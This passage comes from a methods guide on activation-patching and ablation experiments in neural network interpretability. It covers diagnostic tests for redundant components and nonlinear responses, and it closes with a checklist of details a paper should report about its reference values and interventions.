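| Another component carries the same information | Replace both components with their means | The joint drop is much larger than the sum of the separate drops |
| Later layers respond only when the signal reverses | Move the head from its clean value to the counterfactual value in steps | The output stays flat at first and then changes sharply |
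| The counterfactual changed something besides the class | Use a donor of the same class with a similar change in wording | The same-class donor also causes a large drop |

The midpoint test is a good first check on the gap between the mean and the counterfactual because it needs no new prompts. If the midpoint causes a drop and the dataset mean doesn't, the researcher should check the mix of inputs used to compute the mean. If neither causes a drop, the researcher should look for a backup component.

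In the small model, replacing either G or H with its mean leaves the logit difference unchanged, but replacing both lowers it by 4, which shows that the two are redundant. Moving H in steps would not be enough to show this. The logit difference stays at 4 until H reaches its midpoint and then falls to 0, but a threshold in a later layer could produce the same curve without any backup.

Finding the second component is harder in a real model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranks possible backups by comparing each candidate's effect when the rest of the model is intact with its effect after other heads have been ablated. When the replacement is random, it uses the same draw in both conditions, so a different draw can't explain a change in the candidate's effect.

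Taking intermediate steps is still useful for checking linearity. Ahmad and colleagues changed the activations of the neurons behind true-or-false judgments in such steps and measured the contributions of later neurons and other directions. They fitted straight lines to the contributions at the clean value, the midpoint and the counterfactual value, then used the lines to predict the contributions halfway between these points. The typical error was within 9% of each direction's range. Beyond the counterfactual value, the response levelled off, so a large replacement can misrepresent how the model responds to smaller ones.

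If the tests support redundancy and a necessary constant, the researcher can report more than "the head is important." They can report that the head carries the class, that a false value from it can override the right answer, and that the model does not need the head's class signal as long as the head's average output stays in place.

### What to report

A second reference is most valuable when a test replaces nearly the whole model. *Through the Looking Glass* replaced a selected set of components with zeros, means or random donors, and the results differed by at most seven percentage points. When it replaced everything except those components, the model kept its prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with random donors.

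A paper should give readers enough detail to repeat the intervention and judge what it removed:

- **The reference and its source:** State the value, the inputs it came from, their number and class balance, and how far it typically moves the activation.
- **Token positions:** State which positions the intervention changes and whether each has its own reference.
- **Point of intervention:** State whether the replacement applies to a whole component or a single connection. For an attention head, also state whether it comes before or after the output projection.
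- **Direction:** State whether the test uses noising or denoising, and whether it changes the circuit or everything outside it.
- **Number of donors:** State how many donors each input receives and whether every component uses the same ones.
- **Spread across inputs:** Show the range and the worst cases as well as the average, and include any inputs that failed a matching step.
- **A second reference:** Choose one that tests a specific alternative explanation, and report the result even if it disagrees with the first.
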